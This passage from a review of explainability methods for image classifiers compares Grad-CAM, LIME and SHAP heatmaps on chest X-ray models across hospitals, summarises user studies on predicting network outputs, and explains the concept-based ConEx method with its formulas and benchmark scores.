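In Hanoi, adding the heatmap made the detector worse. At NIH, when confidence was equal, DenseNet-121's findings were slightly more often wrong if their maps were more concentrated, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with more concentrated maps were more often right. The relationship shifted in the same direction for LIME and SHAP, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM. Much of it probably came from a different mix of findings, because concentration was close to useless within single types of finding at both places. When the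 researchers refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi, it treated concentration as a sign that a finding was correct, but it did not become reliably better.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. If a hospital kept only the more confident half, that share would fall to 42.1%. If it kept the half with the higher chest concentration, the share would fall only to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by chest concentration raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%.

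Heatmaps were more informative about findings that DenseNet-121 missed. Missed findings had higher chest concentration than findings it was right not to report, probably because the X-ray contained some evidence, but too little to reach the threshold. The network's confidence already captured most of this information. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital, heatmaps improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three cases, but a hospital would have to collect those labels first.

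The heatmaps for the same finding also changed between hospitals. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and were not more concentrated for any finding. With ViT-B/16, concentration increased for some findings and decreased for others. A hospital could use such a shift to detect that its X-rays differ from the training data, but not to determine whether the predictions have become worse.

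A simpler fault, a threshold from NIH that no longer fitted at Stanford, did more harm. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. A hospital can correct this without heatmaps by choosing a new threshold on a sample of its own X-rays.

Chest concentration is a crude summary of a heatmap, because a heatmap that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right still gets a perfect score. A radiologist might notice the mismatch, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps. They cite an earlier randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. In their own results, most false alarms also had heatmaps concentrated on the chest, so doctors should not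 treat such a heatmap as confirmation of the model's diagnosis.

### Predicting what a network will do

If an explanation teaches people how a network works, they should be able to predict its answers to new pictures. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how useful heatmap methods are in three realistic scenarios, in experiments with 1,150 participants. The benefit varied widely between scenarios, and Colin and colleagues recommend developing other kinds of explanation rather than only refining heatmaps.

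*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such experiments in more detail. Participants first saw five pictures with the network's predictions, and some also saw explanations. They then predicted the network's output for seven new pictures. In one scenario, the network classified huskies and wolves after training on biased pictures. Participants who relied only on their own knowledge of the two animals would predict its answers badly, so they had to learn what the network used. In another, the network performed a task that was hard for untrained people, and participants had to work out its strategy. Uninformative explanations made participants' predictions worse, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than no explanation.

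Checking people's conclusions against the network's actual answers is a better test of an explanation than asking whether it seems good, because it shows whether those conclusions are right. The result still depends on the reader as well as the method, so a faithful heatmap can fail because people can't interpret it. That may have happened in Kim and colleagues' study, where workers drew the right conclusion from heatmaps in only 52% of cases.

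Some newer studies ask people easier questions and don't measure whether they can discover a shortcut. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether a gradient heatmap gave them enough information to understand the network's decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure plausibility. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people named the class that a heatmap focused on in photos with at least two objects. This measures how readable the maps are, much like the naming test in the original Grad-CAM paper.

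### One heatmap per concept

Some methods draw a separate heatmap for each concept, to show what the evidence is as well as where it is. Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used on the faces and the woodpecker, draws one for each filter. People don't have to name the concepts in advance, but they have to interpret each filter afterwards.

*ConEx* starts from names. A language model lists typical attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in the pictures. The method keeps attributes that are common enough in the class and cover enough of the object, and it computes a CAV for each. It then averages the CAV over all positions, which leaves one number $v_h$ for each feature map $A^h$, and adds up the weighted maps:

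$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h v_h A^h\Big)$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with the concept vector in place of the averaged gradients. The map $M$ shows where the network detects the concept, whether or not the concept matters for the class. *ConEx* therefore multiplies it by a second map, which uses relevance propagation to trace the class score back to the feature maps. To weight each concept, it blanks out the region where the concept appears and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

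$$w=\frac{P_c(x)-P_c(x\text{ without the concept})}{P_c(x)}$$

If a zebra photo has a zebra probability of 0.9, and blanking out the stripes lowers it to 0.3, the weight for "striped" is 0.67. If blanking out the hooves lowers it to 0.81, the weight for "hooves" is 0.1. The user sees a separate map for each concept, and the weighted sum of these maps replaces the usual heatmap.

On ImageNet photos and a ResNet-50, *ConEx* had a smaller deletion area than Grad-CAM (0.085 against 0.127) and a larger insertion area (0.591 against 0.548). Both results favour *ConEx*, but it chooses its weights by blanking out parts of the picture, which is close to what these two tests do. *ConEx* also did better on FunnyBirds, a benchmark that measures how much each part of a bird matters by changing the parts in controlled ways. It scored 0.92 for separating the evidence for different classes, against 0.68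 for Grad-CAM, but it received the list of parts in advance, which may have helped.

In one study, 58 participants each saw a picture with one highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five. They were right 72% of the time with *ConEx* and 58% with ACE, the earlier method that finds concepts automatically. Guessing would give 20%. People could therefore recognise the concepts fairly well, but the study did not test whether they could find a fault in the network.

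*ConEx* may be poorly suited to finding shortcuts. A language model that lists the attributes of a hornbill is unlikely to mention a photographer's watermark, and the requirement that concepts cover the object favours properties of the object itself. If the network relies on a background artefact, a faithful explanation has to include it, yet *ConEx* presents it as an advantage that its concepts may keep such artefacts out. The method also works with a fixed list of concepts, as it did on FunnyBirds, so an analyst who already suspects a watermark could presumably add "watermark" to the list.
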